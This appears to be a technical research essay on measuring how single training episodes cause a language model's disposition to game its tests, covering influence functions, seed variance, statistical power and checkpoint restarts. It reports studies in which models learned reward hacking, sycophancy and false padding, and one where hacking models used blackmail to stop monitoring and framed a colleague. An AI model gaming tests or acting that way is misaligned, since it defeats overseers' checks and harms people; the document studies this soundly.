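The doubling map doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, so starting from 0.3 it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. If the start is shifted by one millionth, the shift doubles at every step and reaches 0.52 after 19 steps. Suppose the measurement Y is 1 if the number after 19 steps is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the start is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the shift changes Y in 95% of runs.

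The per-run effect still exists. It is exactly 1 or −1 in most runs, and anyone who knows the starting value precisely can calculate it. But its sign depends on digits far past the decimal point in that value, so it is unstable in the sense that matters for crediting a cause.

The average effect is exactly zero, because a uniformly random number is still uniformly random after a shift if values above 1 wrap around. Y therefore has the same distribution with and without the shift, so the distributional effect is also zero. But the shift turns Y on in 47.6% of runs and off in another 47.6%.

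Derivatives are misleading here. In every run, the derivative of the number after 19 steps with respect to the start is 2¹⁹, or 524,288, except at isolated points where the number jumps from 1 back to 0. The average of the derivatives is therefore also 524,288. But the derivative of the average is zero, because the sudden drops cancel the gradual rises, and a derivative taken within one run leaves out the drops.

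A small change in a token's probability usually leaves the sampled token unchanged. Suppose a policy writes token X if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below X's probability, and token Y otherwise. Removing an episode from training raises X's probability from 0.500 to 0.501. If the policies trained with and without the episode use the same random number, they write the same token 99.9% of the time. In the other 0.1% of cases, the number falls between 0.500 and 0.501, and removing the episode changes the token from Y to X.

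As with unrolled differentiation, the per-run derivative is zero in almost every run, because a small enough change doesn't switch any token. But the average over runs does change, because the share of runs with token X rises smoothly, by exactly as much as the probability does. In the doubling map, by contrast, the per-run derivatives are enormous but the average doesn't change.

The engineer's two runs can still diverge even though the derivative is zero. If an update changed each token's probability by 0.001 in this way, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one changed token. Even with a change of one millionth per token, a round of 256 such answers would have a 23% chance. One changed token can alter the rest of the answer and its reward, and therefore the next update. Over a hundred rounds, the runs would probably diverge somewhere even if no single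 update amplified the difference in weights.

### What RL-IF's sampling term estimates

The token example can help test whether RL-IF's sampling term describes the engineer's own run or an average. Suppose writing token X raises a weight by 1 and writing Y leaves it unchanged. Increasing the probability of X from 0.500 to 0.501 increases the weight's average rise from 0.500 to 0.501, so the average effect is 0.001. The effect on an individual run is 0 in 99.9% of runs and 1 in the rest.

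RL-IF's formula multiplies the push from the sampled token by the relative change in that token's probability. If the run produced X, the estimate is 1 × 0.001/0.500 = 0.002. If it produced Y, the push was zero, so the estimate is zero. These outcomes are equally likely, so the mean estimate is 0.001. The sampling term is therefore a noisy estimate of the average effect. When the run produced X, the token would have been X under either policy, so the true effect on that run was zero, not the estimated 0.002.

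The derivation by Liu and colleagues confirms this. They differentiate the expected update, which averages over all the data the policy could have collected, and then approximate that average with the minibatch from the actual run. The optimisation term instead uses the run's own data throughout, so it describes the effect in this run with the data held fixed. RL-IF with both terms therefore combines that effect with an estimate of an average change from a single sample.

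This mixture is closer to the conditional average than to the per-run effect. Rege's exact correction for changed data multiplies the final outcome by the change in the log-probability of everything that follows, while RL-IF approximates the outcome as a linear function of each minibatch. The two methods agree on average if each minibatch moves the model only slightly and later training responds smoothly, but they can differ widely if one unusual batch can push the model towards a different disposition.

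In practice, Liu and colleagues also replace the probability of a whole sample, including the situation in which the policy acted, with the probability of the action alone. This leaves out part of the sampling effect, because a changed policy would often reach different situations. In a language model, for example, the situation for the 57th token includes the 56 tokens before it, which the policy also wrote.

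The engineer could still use RL-IF to estimate what usually follows from an episode like hers. But it can't show whether a specific token in her own run would have changed, which is a question about the per-run effect with regenerated data.

### When averaging restores a usable derivative

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues met a similar problem in robotics in their 2018 paper *PIPPS*. They studied policy search, where a program improves a controller by simulating many attempts at a task. One task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. Each attempt lasted 3 seconds, with 10 control decisions per second. They held the random numbers fixed and differentiated the loss of the simulated attempts with respect to the controller's settings. The result is called a pathwise gradient because it follows each simulated path step by step.

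This worked well for some settings. When they changed the settings in one direction, however, the variance of the gradient rose by a factor of about 400,000, and they estimated that an accurate gradient would take around 400 million simulated attempts. The calculation was correct. With the random numbers fixed, the gradient was the exact derivative of the average cost over their 1,000 attempts, but this average was full of tiny bumps unrelated to the overall trend.

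The likelihood-ratio gradient, a different method, still worked. It multiplies the cost of each attempt by the change in the log-probability of what happened, much like Rege's correction. It never differentiates the cost, so the bumps don't affect it in the same way. Parmas and colleagues also estimated the slope by changing the settings enough to step over the bumps, and the result agreed with the likelihood-ratio gradient. They took this as strong evidence that an average over infinitely many attempts would be smooth. These derivatives are taken through the steps of one simulated attempt rather than through updates to a model, but the mathematics of long chains of steps is similar.

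A short calculation shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose a random quantity u follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and some change shifts it by s before a chaotic process turns it into an outcome Y between 0 and 1. Shifting u is the same as shifting its bell curve, so

d/ds E[Y(u + s)] = E[Y(u) · u] / σ² at s = 0

The right-hand side contains no derivative of Y. However erratic Y is, this slope is never more than about 0.4/σ, so a shift of one hundredth of σ changes the average outcome by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The effect is this small only because randomness enters at the same place as the change and is large compared with it.

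The benefit depends on having enough randomness. Parmas and colleagues found that, with one choice of cost function, the likelihood-ratio method learned the task in 57% of experiments at their lowest noise level and 96% at a higher one. For a method that combined both kinds of gradient, adding artificial noise to the simulations raised the success rate at the lowest noise level from 82% to 96%.

Training a language model meets these conditions only in part. Token probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so averaging over random tokens smooths out the sudden switches from one token to another. But sampling tokens doesn't add smoothly distributed noise to the weights. Given the later episodes, a deterministic machine produces one final model, and the product of (I − ηH) terms can still make that model very sensitive to the initial difference. The average over tokens may then be differentiable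 but have a derivative that is too large, or changes too fast, to be useful.

The average outcome can also have no derivative. If a model always writes its most probable token, raising a token's probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001 can change the answer in every run that reaches the same point with the same weights, which makes the average outcome jump. Some chaotic systems similarly lack linear response, which is the smooth response of a long-run average to a small change. A standard example is the logistic map, x → r · x(1 − x). Values of r for which it behaves chaotically lie extremely close to values for which almost every start leads to the same short repeating cycle. Averaging over random starts doesn't make the long-run average vary smoothly with r.

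We don't know which kind of system the engineer's training run resembles. But the expected effect doesn't require a derivative, so it exists even if the average outcome jumps somewhere between full weight and zero weight. She would then have to estimate it by retraining many times, which takes more computation than using a derivative.

### Measuring the effect over a shorter horizon

If differences grow over a long run, a researcher could measure the episode's effect soon after it happens. Hu and colleagues do this with one-round attribution, which scores each record in the latest batch by how closely its gradient matches the gradient of a target, such as a better return, at a nearby point in training.

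Short-horizon predictions tend to be more accurate. In their supervised tests, Deng and colleagues found that the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect when very few updates remained, even at learning rates where predictions over the full run were poor. They also chose training data by predicting each example's effect a set number of updates ahead. The best number was 5 at their highest learning rate, 10 at a tenth of that rate, and 25 at a hundredth of it. This fits a trade-off in which predicting further ahead provides more information but adds more error.

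Measuring influence over a short horizon can also give the wrong answer about the long run. On LunarLander, Liu and colleagues removed single time steps and followed the effects over an increasing number of rounds. They show two steps that helped stabilize the lander but looked harmful at first and beneficial only after more rounds. One-round scores also tended to overrate steps from late in an episode. Two chosen examples don't show how common reversals are, but this systematic bias suggests that they aren't isolated cases.

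Filtering experiments give similar evidence. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF without its sampling term to remove harmful samples over windows of up to five rounds. Across six control tasks, this matched the performance of ordinary training with 42.8% fewer rounds of data collection on average. On all six, it also needed less data than filtering by one-round scores. On the two walking robots, the benefit levelled off at a horizon of about five rounds and sometimes fell slightly at longer horizons. Liu and colleagues attribute this limit to a growing mismatch between the old data and the retrained policy, so it isn't a measure of how fast differences grow. The two filters also measure the target at different points in training, so the horizon isn't the only difference between them.

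Rege includes the horizon length in the definition of the effect. A depth-limited version of his target includes the altered policy's influence on later data for only L rounds. A short-window method then estimates a precisely defined quantity, and Rege's framework bounds the difference between that quantity and the full effect. The choice of L can still change the answer. In Rege's two-round bandit, regenerating the second round instead of replaying it reversed the sign of the effect.

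Five rounds may be far too few for the engineer. If the fake test function appeared at step 30 and she cares about the model at step 150, the effect has 120 steps to develop. In the simplified example of spreading exploits, a difference in log-odds grows by only about 11% in the first 10 rounds, but grows 25-fold by the time half the answers game the tests. If she measured after 10 rounds, she would find that the episode had raised the rate of gaming by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and she would probably dismiss it.

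She could predict the long-term effect from the short-term one if she knew how differences grow over time. This is easy in the simplified example because growth depends only on the current rate of gaming, and she could measure that in ordinary runs without removing anything. If growth also depends on which tokens the policy happens to sample, the same early difference can lead to more gaming in one run and less in another. Measuring the early difference more precisely wouldn't then help her predict the result.

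## Whether one episode's effect can be measured above seed variation

Suppose the engineer loads the weights saved just before the update and trains ten continuations with the fake test function at full weight and ten with it at zero weight, each with its own seed. Within each set, the rates of gaming have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the two averages are almost equal. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.9 points in each direction, so she can't rule out that the episode raises or lowers the rate by one point.

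An expected effect can be exactly zero, as in the doubling map, and more runs then only narrow the confidence interval around zero. If the effect is 0.01 points, enough runs would distinguish it from zero. With fewer runs, the two cases look the same, so failing to find an effect only puts an upper limit on its size.

Seed variation makes an episode's average effect hard to measure, but not its effect in a single run. On a deterministic machine, the per-run effect is the difference in score between two runs with the same seed, one with the episode and one without. The test set limits how small a difference can be detected. If the model gives one fixed answer to each of 1,000 test problems, its score changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. An average effect of 0.01 points could then mean that the episode changes the result on a single problem in one run out of ten.

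### The number of runs it takes

Suppose each arm of the experiment (with the episode and without it) has n runs with independent seeds, and the scores in both arms have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

SE = σ · √(2/n)

A test at the 5% level reports an effect when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference varies around the true effect δ. It passes the threshold in 80% of experiments if δ lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so δ has to be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

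n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

With σ = 2 points and δ = 0.01 points, the engineer needs about 630,000 runs per arm. A full run took 49 processor-hours in the SimHack experiments, so the two arms together would take one processor about 7,000 years. If she instead removes 100 such episodes and their effects add up to one point, she needs about 63 runs per arm, or about 6,200 processor-hours in total. The effect is 100 times as large, so the number of runs falls by a factor of 10,000.

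Running too few seeds can also produce false discoveries. With five runs per arm and σ = 2, only measured differences above about 2.5 points count as significant. If the true effect is 0.01 points, every significant result overstates its size at least 250-fold, and nearly half have the wrong sign. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

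The formula also needs a value for σ, which can be estimated only roughly from a few runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised learning to fine-tune a language model to reason in Greek, and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting an effect of 3.2 points with 90% power would take about 40 seeds per arm, more than they could run. But three runs are consistent with any true standard deviation from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed per arm could be anywhere from about 11 to nearly 1,600.

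Their runs also show how much σ depends on what is measured. In all three, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If gaming varied that much, detecting a one-point effect would take about 6,400 runs per arm.

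Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do such calculations for deep reinforcement learning. They warn that the results can be inaccurate when the data violate the test's assumptions, as disposition scores that cluster near 0 and 1 would. Testing only the averages could also miss a change in the spread or shape of the distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve, detecting a 10% change in their standard deviation takes about 860 runs per arm. A change from one cluster to two distant ones, as in the engineer's earlier example, would be obvious after ten runs per arm.

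### What shared random draws can save

The engineer can reduce the noise by giving each run with the episode a partner without it that shares its random draws. Luck that raises or lowers both scores then cancels in the difference. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of paired runs, the variance of one difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

and the number of pairs she needs is

n ≈ 15.7 · (1 − ρ) · σ²/δ²

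Detecting the effect of 0.01 points would take 63,000 pairs if ρ = 0.9, 6,300 if ρ = 0.99, and 63 if ρ = 0.9999.

High correlations do occur in some learning systems. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, studied an economic simulator in which a government learns a tax policy for 100 households. Sharma compared learning with and without universal basic income as an extra policy option, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation ρ ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. Under one objective, adding this option lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired runs by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when it did not.

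Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. In support of this, adding basic income under a fixed seed typically changed average GDP by less than 15% of the variation between seeds.

Sensitive dependence would undo the benefit of sharing random draws by sending the two runs of a pair to different solutions. Suppose that after the episode is removed, a share q of pairs stay almost identical, while the rest end up as different as unrelated runs. Then the correlation ρ between paired runs is roughly q. If half the pairs separate, the engineer still needs about 315,000 pairs. If all of them separate, sharing draws saves nothing. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent seeds.

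A low ρ also means the per-run effects are large. Their standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 2.8 points when σ = 2 and ρ = 0. Removing the episode could therefore change a typical run by a few points while changing the average by only 0.01.

The small size of the intervention helps the engineer measure its effect. In a simulation of a treatment to prevent maternal deaths, Klein and colleagues found that paired runs were more strongly correlated when the treatment covered 10% of cases than when it covered 90%, and that matching random numbers to events gave higher correlations than reusing a seed. Removing one episode is a much smaller change than treating 10% of cases, but this only helps if the change stays small for the rest of training. That is more likely for an episode near the end of the run than for one at step 30.

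If matching every draw is impractical, the engineer could give each class of event its own stream of random numbers, a simpler method that Buffalo and colleagues describe. A separate stream for prompt order would keep both runs on the same prompts even after their answers diverge. Draws within a stream can still become misaligned between the runs, so ρ would probably be lower than with full matching.

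She can't know ρ in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences directly. Even then, the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, which leaves a sevenfold range in the number of pairs she might need.

### What the RL-IF retraining tests measured

Liu and colleagues, who tested RL-IF, write that the effects of individual records have an "extremely low signal-to-noise ratio". Removing one record often barely changes the final policy, while randomness in the interaction with the environment makes retrained runs differ substantially.

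A record in their control tasks is a single time step, so these effects may be much smaller than those of an episode. If an episode had 200 steps with equal effects in the same direction, detecting its total effect would take 1/40,000 as many runs as detecting the effect of one step. The reduction would be smaller if the steps had effects in different directions.

This is why their tests on the walking robots Ant and HalfCheetah removed 4,096 time steps at once, as many as the policy collects in one round. They used 100 random subsets of this size, retrained 32 times for each, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. RL-IF's rank correlations were 0.192 and 0.218, compared with 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn, which only compares gradients. But RL-IF's predictions accounted for only about 4% and 5% of the variation in the rankings.

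The FrozenLake experiment removed single items and used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects. The correlation was 0.687 (standard error 0.041) for RL-IF with its sampling term and 0.538 (standard error 0.165) for TracIn, so the size of TracIn's advantage over chance is less certain.

No formula could have predicted the measured effects this well if they were only noise. A single removal can therefore have a measurable average effect in reinforcement learning, at least in a small task over two rounds.

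All three experiments average over many resampled futures, so they estimate an expected effect, although RL-LOO is defined for a single run. A correlation of 0.687 with that average is little evidence of whether RL-IF could predict how removing an item would have changed a specific run.

Liu and colleagues also tested single removals with the later data held fixed. In these tests, RL-IF's predictions correlated highly with the results of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly as the number of rounds tracked rose from one to five. Frozen-data replay involves no new sampling, so environment noise can't hide a small effect.

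### Scoring predictions on groups

The tests on Ant and HalfCheetah use the linear datamodeling score, a standard way to evaluate attribution methods. A researcher retrains on many random subsets of the training data and predicts the outcome for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its items. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual average outcomes. One can also add up the scores of the removed items to predict the change in outcome, as Liu and colleagues do. Both sums assume that effects are additive, meaning that a group's effect equals the total of its members' effects.

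Removing a group of training examples can give a clear result when removing a single example doesn't. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared attribution methods on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, and retrained without each image in turn. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, every method predicted the effects of single removals better than chance. For a small neural network, none of the methods worked well on single removals, but some predicted the results for random halves of the data. These experiments used supervised learning. They also don't show whether the methods were wrong about single images or whether training noise hid the true effects.

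*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* provides a way to separate these explanations. It writes the outcome of one retraining on a subset S as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where ξ is the training randomness, F(S) is the average outcome over that randomness, and ε is noise that averages to zero. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of F between subsets. If a researcher averages R retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation that she measures is

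measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The paper estimates λ in three supervised settings, training on random halves of the data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, λ is 3.43. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would therefore have a measured correlation of about 0.24 with one retraining per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty. Adding more subsets wouldn't remove this bias.

The formula also allows a rough check on the reinforcement learning results, because even a perfect predictor's measured correlation can't exceed 1/√(1 + λ/R). If we take FrozenLake's correlation of 0.687 at face value, with R = 256, then λ for single removals there was at most about 290. On the robots, noise alone could explain the low correlations only if λ was above 600 for subsets of thousands of steps. That seems high, so errors in RL-IF or non-additive effects probably contributed.

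We can use the three estimates of λ to work out how hard it would be to measure a single item's effect. If we choose half of N items at random and their effects add up, the variance between subsets is about N/4 times the typical squared effect of one item. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that factor is 12,500, so the noise-to-signal ratio for a single image is about 3.43 × 12,500, or 43,000. Multiplying this ratio by 15.7 gives the number of runs needed per arm.

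| Supervised setting | Training items | λ for random halves | Implied runs per arm for a typical single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 3.43 | 670,000 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 50,000 | 0.19 | 37,000 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (text prediction) | 4,656 | 0.39 | 7,100 |

The engineer's estimate of 630,000 runs is thus not absurd, though no policy collects its own data in these settings. The GPT-2 figure is also more favorable because that experiment used the same seeds for every subset, and its estimate of λ leaves out any shift that a seed causes in all subsets alike. The last column describes typical items, and an item with ten times the typical effect would need one-hundredth as many runs.

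### Dividing a retraining budget

A researcher who can afford N retrainings has to divide them between subsets and repeats. With R repeats each, she can test N/R subsets. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation*, the error in the estimated correlation then has a bound that grows in proportion to

√(R/N) + λ/R

The first term is the error from testing too few subsets, and the second is the bias from noisy outcomes. With 1,000 retrainings, repeating each subset five times allows 200 subsets, while repeating each twenty times reduces the bias but allows only 50. The best R grows with the cube root of the budget, and the error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings.

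The paper corrects the correlation by estimating the noise variance and subtracting it. Repeats on the same subset differ only because of noise, so averaging their variance over all subsets gives the noise variance. Dividing this by the number of repeats per subset and subtracting the result from the variance of the subset averages gives an estimate of the true variance between subsets. Two repeats per subset are enough, and halving the error then takes only four times as many retrainings.

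In the three supervised settings, the correction reproduced the usual score based on five repeats with two to five times fewer retrainings. On CIFAR-10, using it with two repeats also reduced a bias that remained after averaging twenty repeats without it. A separate correction for the bias in rank correlations based on few subsets made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96.

The correction reduces the number of runs needed to evaluate an attribution method, but not the number needed to measure one item's effect. It works because the noise can be estimated over hundreds of subsets, and the outcome of any particular subset remains as noisy as before. The engineer could use it to check whether a method's predictions are good on average, but she would still need the full number of runs to verify its prediction for her fake test function.

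### The case for claims about groups only

A skeptic could conclude that only groups or kinds of episode deserve causal claims. If verifying a claim takes 630,000 runs per arm, nobody will ever verify or refute it. A claim about 100 similar exploits takes dozens of runs to test, and another laboratory could repeat the test with its own seeds. Groups also suit most decisions, since an engineer filtering data will remove a kind of episode. Even the work that developed RL-IF turned to large subsets because single effects were so hard to measure.

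The FrozenLake result counts against a general rule that a single item's effect can't be measured above seed variation, because 256 retraining runs were enough to reveal real differences between single removals. Whether an effect can be measured depends on the ratio of the effect to the noise, and this ratio varies between tasks and between items. The result comes from one small game with two rounds of training, so it doesn't show that the effects of typical episodes in language-model training are measurable.

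The skeptic's position also depends on the episodes' effects adding up. The figure of 63 runs is based on 100 episodes each contributing 0.01 points in the same direction. If their signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.1 points, and detecting it would take about 6,300 runs per arm. A group's effect is therefore easy to measure only if its episodes have similar effects, and a researcher who groups episodes by appearance may not know whether they do.

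Even a well-measured group effect may reveal little about the individual episodes in the group. Suppose a batch contains 100 rewarded exploits, any one of which is enough to make gaming spread. Removing all of them prevents gaming, but removing only one changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Dividing the group's effect by 100 would give each exploit a share that no removal experiment would reproduce.

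But anyone who accepts that a group of episodes has an effect must also accept that removing a single episode sometimes has one. Suppose removing all 100 exploits from the batch lowers the average rate of gaming by one point. If the engineer instead removes them one at a time, without putting any back, the 100 changes must add up to one point, however the exploits interact. At least one removal must therefore lower the rate by 0.01 points or more, though which one may depend on the order. The skeptic is still right that a group's effect can be measured when the effects of its members can't.

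The engineer suspected that one episode made the difference between an honest model and one that games its tests. If 90% of continuations end in gaming with the episode and 10% without it, seven runs per arm give more than 80% power to detect the effect. An effect that large would be far from typical, and she would have to find the episode first. Testing every episode in a run would take a huge number of continuations and produce many false alarms, so she would need to shortlist episodes with an attribution method and then test those using fresh seeds.

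## What each definition says about how a disposition arose

Suppose the engineer finds that 90% of continuations end in gaming when the model learns from the fake test function, and 10% when it doesn't. She now knows where this model's habit probably came from. A colleague planning the next run asks why their training procedure produces models that game tests. She can't answer him from this result, because her test held the history of one run fixed and his run will have a different history.

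Her question is about what philosophers call singular causation, and his is about what they call general causation. The two questions can have opposite answers. For example, buying a particular lottery ticket can make one person rich, although buying tickets makes people poorer on average.

### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

The per-run effect answers the engineer's question most directly, because it lets her claim that her model would have been honest without the episode, given the random draws the two runs share. If she has only the two sets of continuations, she can claim that after this history, learning from the episode raised the chance of gaming from 10% to 90%, but neither claim applies to any other run.

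To answer her colleague, she has to change something that other runs also have, such as the reward, the starting model, the prompts or a kind of episode, and then average over fresh runs. She can use the expected effect to make a claim such as "ignoring the first rewarded exploit in each run lowers the share of runs that end in gaming by five percentage points". If a change mainly affects how much the runs differ, she can use the distributional effect to make a claim such as "closing the loophole halves the share of runs that game nearly every test". She could make either claim without knowing what caused the behaviour of the particular model she is studying.

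Most experiments on reward hacking in language models concern the training procedure. For example, Deng and colleagues found that presenting coding problems from easy to hard, or sampling more answers per prompt, makes gaming spread sooner. When they used their simulator to choose a better schedule for the same problems, training ran 96.6% longer before gaming took over.

How useful it is to look for a single episode depends on how often the procedure produces the disposition.

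### When nearly every run ends in gaming

Suppose 95% of seeds produce a model that games its tests. A simple model of training shows why removing one episode then rarely matters. Let each of 150 rounds have the same small chance q of producing an exploit that catches on, after which the model games its tests for good. The share of runs that end in gaming is

P = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁵⁰

and a share of 95% requires q to be about 2%. If an exploit caught on at round 30 and the engineer gives it zero weight, 120 rounds remain in which another could catch on. The model still ends up gaming with a probability of about 91%, so the removal lowers the chance by only 9 points. Timing matters, though. If the exploit caught on at round 140, only ten rounds remain, and removing it lowers the chance of gaming to 18%.

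The way many language models learn may add to this redundancy. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and described the available hacks in the system prompt. They measured advantages against the group mean, so the model learned nothing more from a group once every answer in it hacked the tests. They infer that the model learns roughly the same total amount from hacks in each run, whether hacking starts early or late. If so, removing one hack leaves the model slightly short of the point where learning stops, and later hacks make up the difference.

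The cause of such a disposition lies in the reward, in the starting model or in a whole kind of episode. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports very short runs of 320 answers each, in which the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with all five seeds, from 56.2% to 97.8% on average. But the starting model's accepted answers were already mostly wrong, so the habit cannot have originated in any reinforcement learning episode. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a trace of bad demonstrations in earlier supervised fine-tuning can start hacking in models that otherwise resist it. An engineer who searched only the reinforcement learning logs would miss such a cause.

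A researcher can estimate in advance how many rewarded episodes could substitute for one another in reinforcing an exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies training in which a second language model judges the answers and sometimes accepts strings that contain no answer, such as "Thought process:". Its method calculates the expected number of rewarded cases among the 256 answers in a training step from how often the starting model writes each kind of string and how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

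Suppose the starting model writes one kind of string in 1.2% of its answers and the judge accepts half of them. The run would then contain about 1.5 rewarded cases per step, or 230 over 150 steps, and removing any one of them would make little difference. If the model writes the string in 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts 1% of those, the same run would contain about one rewarded case. These figures use the starting model's rates, which change as soon as the model learns from a rewarded case, but they show roughly whether one episode could be decisive.

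### When a minority of runs do

If only 30% of seeds end in gaming, q in the simple model is about 0.24%. Removing the exploit that caught on at round 30 now lowers the chance of gaming from 100% to 25%, so this run probably would not have ended in gaming without that episode.

Whether the exploit is a repeatable cause depends on why it caught on, which the simple model leaves out. The engineer can check the logs of the runs that stayed honest for rewarded exploits. If there are none, exploits may be a rare but dependable cause, and inserting one into an honest run should often make that run start gaming. If there are as many as in her run, most exploits don't lead to gaming, and hers did because of the state the policy was in or the episodes that followed. Rege makes the more general point that identical content counts as a different causal event when it arrives at a different time, because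 it meets a different learner.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, ten times with different random seeds on programming problems that had one visible test and several hidden ones. In seven runs, the finished model passed the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on under 2%. Two runs collapsed and solved nothing. The tenth met the paper's criteria for honesty, but its model passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and never passed all the tests for a problem. The seed therefore determined whether the model gamed the visible test or failed, and no run produced a model that was both honest and competent.

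With ten runs, the true frequency of gaming could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a single exploit would usually have substitutes. It does provide some evidence about the reward's effect. When Jiang and colleagues penalized answers that a classifier flagged from the model's internal states, two of ten runs ended in gaming and seven ended with models that met the criteria for honesty. The drop from seven gaming runs to two could be chance (p ≈ 0.07 on an exact test), but the rise from one honest run to seven is stronger evidence of an effect (p ≈ 0.02).

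### When the score moves gradually in every run

Suppose the rate of gaming rises by 0.4 percentage points per round in every run and reaches 60% after 150 rounds. With 256 episodes per round, each run contains 38,400 episodes, so an episode contributes less than 0.002 percentage points on average. The engineer could rank the episodes by influence, but even the top thousand might explain little of the final rate.

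Small contributions may not simply add up. To test this, she could halve the weight of every rewarded exploit and retrain. If contributions add up, the final rate should fall a lot. If training pushes the model towards gaming until nothing is left to learn, as Jose and Stastny describe, the rate may reach nearly the same level a little later. Each exploit would then have almost no leave-one-out effect, even though the exploits together produced the whole disposition.

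She should also look at each run separately, because averages can make sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% at a different round, their average climbs in ten steps of 10 points.

Both patterns seem to occur. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with ten seeds per experiment in three settings. The model could hack the reward by overwriting coding tests in the first, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis (a form of sycophancy) in the second, and padding biographies with false facts in the third. They report that hacking emerged earlier in some runs than in others. They mainly measure the share of runs that end up hacking, but for the medical and biography settings, where models learned to hack progressively, they also report how often the finished models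 hack.

### Misbehaviour beyond the training task

A model that learns to hack coding tests can also start to misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny scored this misbehavior by averaging ten measures, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague for a violation. Five ordinary runs that learned to hack finished with scores from 0.25 to 0.36. Four runs started from a model that had first trained on synthetic documents presenting hacking as acceptable, and they finished with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

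The two ranges don't overlap, and an exact test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. Nine runs were enough to support a claim about the procedure because the effect was larger than the spread between seeds. Nearly every run that started from the synthetic documents was also hacking after 10 to 15 of its 24 steps, sooner than runs from the ordinary model.

Misbehaviour rose at about the time the models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never did. This suggests that hacking episodes are the relevant kind. But when the system prompt said hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack and scored about as low on misbehaviour as models that never had. A useful description of the kind therefore has to include the prompt, because "a rewarded hack" would group together episodes with very different effects.

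Few studies repeat this kind of training often enough to measure how a disposition varies between seeds, and those that do mostly use four to ten runs per condition. Even if all five of five runs show a disposition, its true frequency could be as low as about half. The studies also rarely report how the outcome depends on events partway through a run, although an engineer can measure this directly.

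### Dating a disposition from saved checkpoints

Let h(t) be the history of the run up to and including round t, and let Y be the final disposition score. Define

V(t) = E[Y | h(t)]

V(t) is the average final score over all the ways the run could continue from round t. In Rege's framework, it is the expected outcome with every episode at full weight. To estimate it, the engineer loads the checkpoint from round t, trains to the end with several fresh seeds, and averages the scores. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state and the run's position in the list of prompts. She must also decide whether the fresh seeds reshuffle the remaining prompts. If they don't, V(t) describes only runs with that prompt order.

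V(0) is the score she would have expected at the start, and after the last round T, V(T) is simply Y. The changes in between add up to the difference, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Y − V(0) = Σ from t = 1 to T of [V(t) − V(t−1)]

Suppose each finished model either has the disposition (1) or lacks it (0), and she runs 20 continuations from each of five checkpoints.

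| Restart after round | Average final score | Change since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | |
| 30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 60 | 0.85 | +0.50 |
| 90 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 120 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 150 (her model) | 1.00 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.70, which is her model's score of 1 minus the expected 0.30. Most of the change happened between rounds 30 and 60, and only that change, with a standard error of about 0.13, is well above the noise. The hundred continuations take as much computation as 60 full runs. If one round accounts for most of the jump, she can find it by halving the interval about five times, restarting from the midpoint each time. If ten rounds contribute 0.05 each, she would need about 1,600 continuations per checkpoint to detect any one of these changes reliably.

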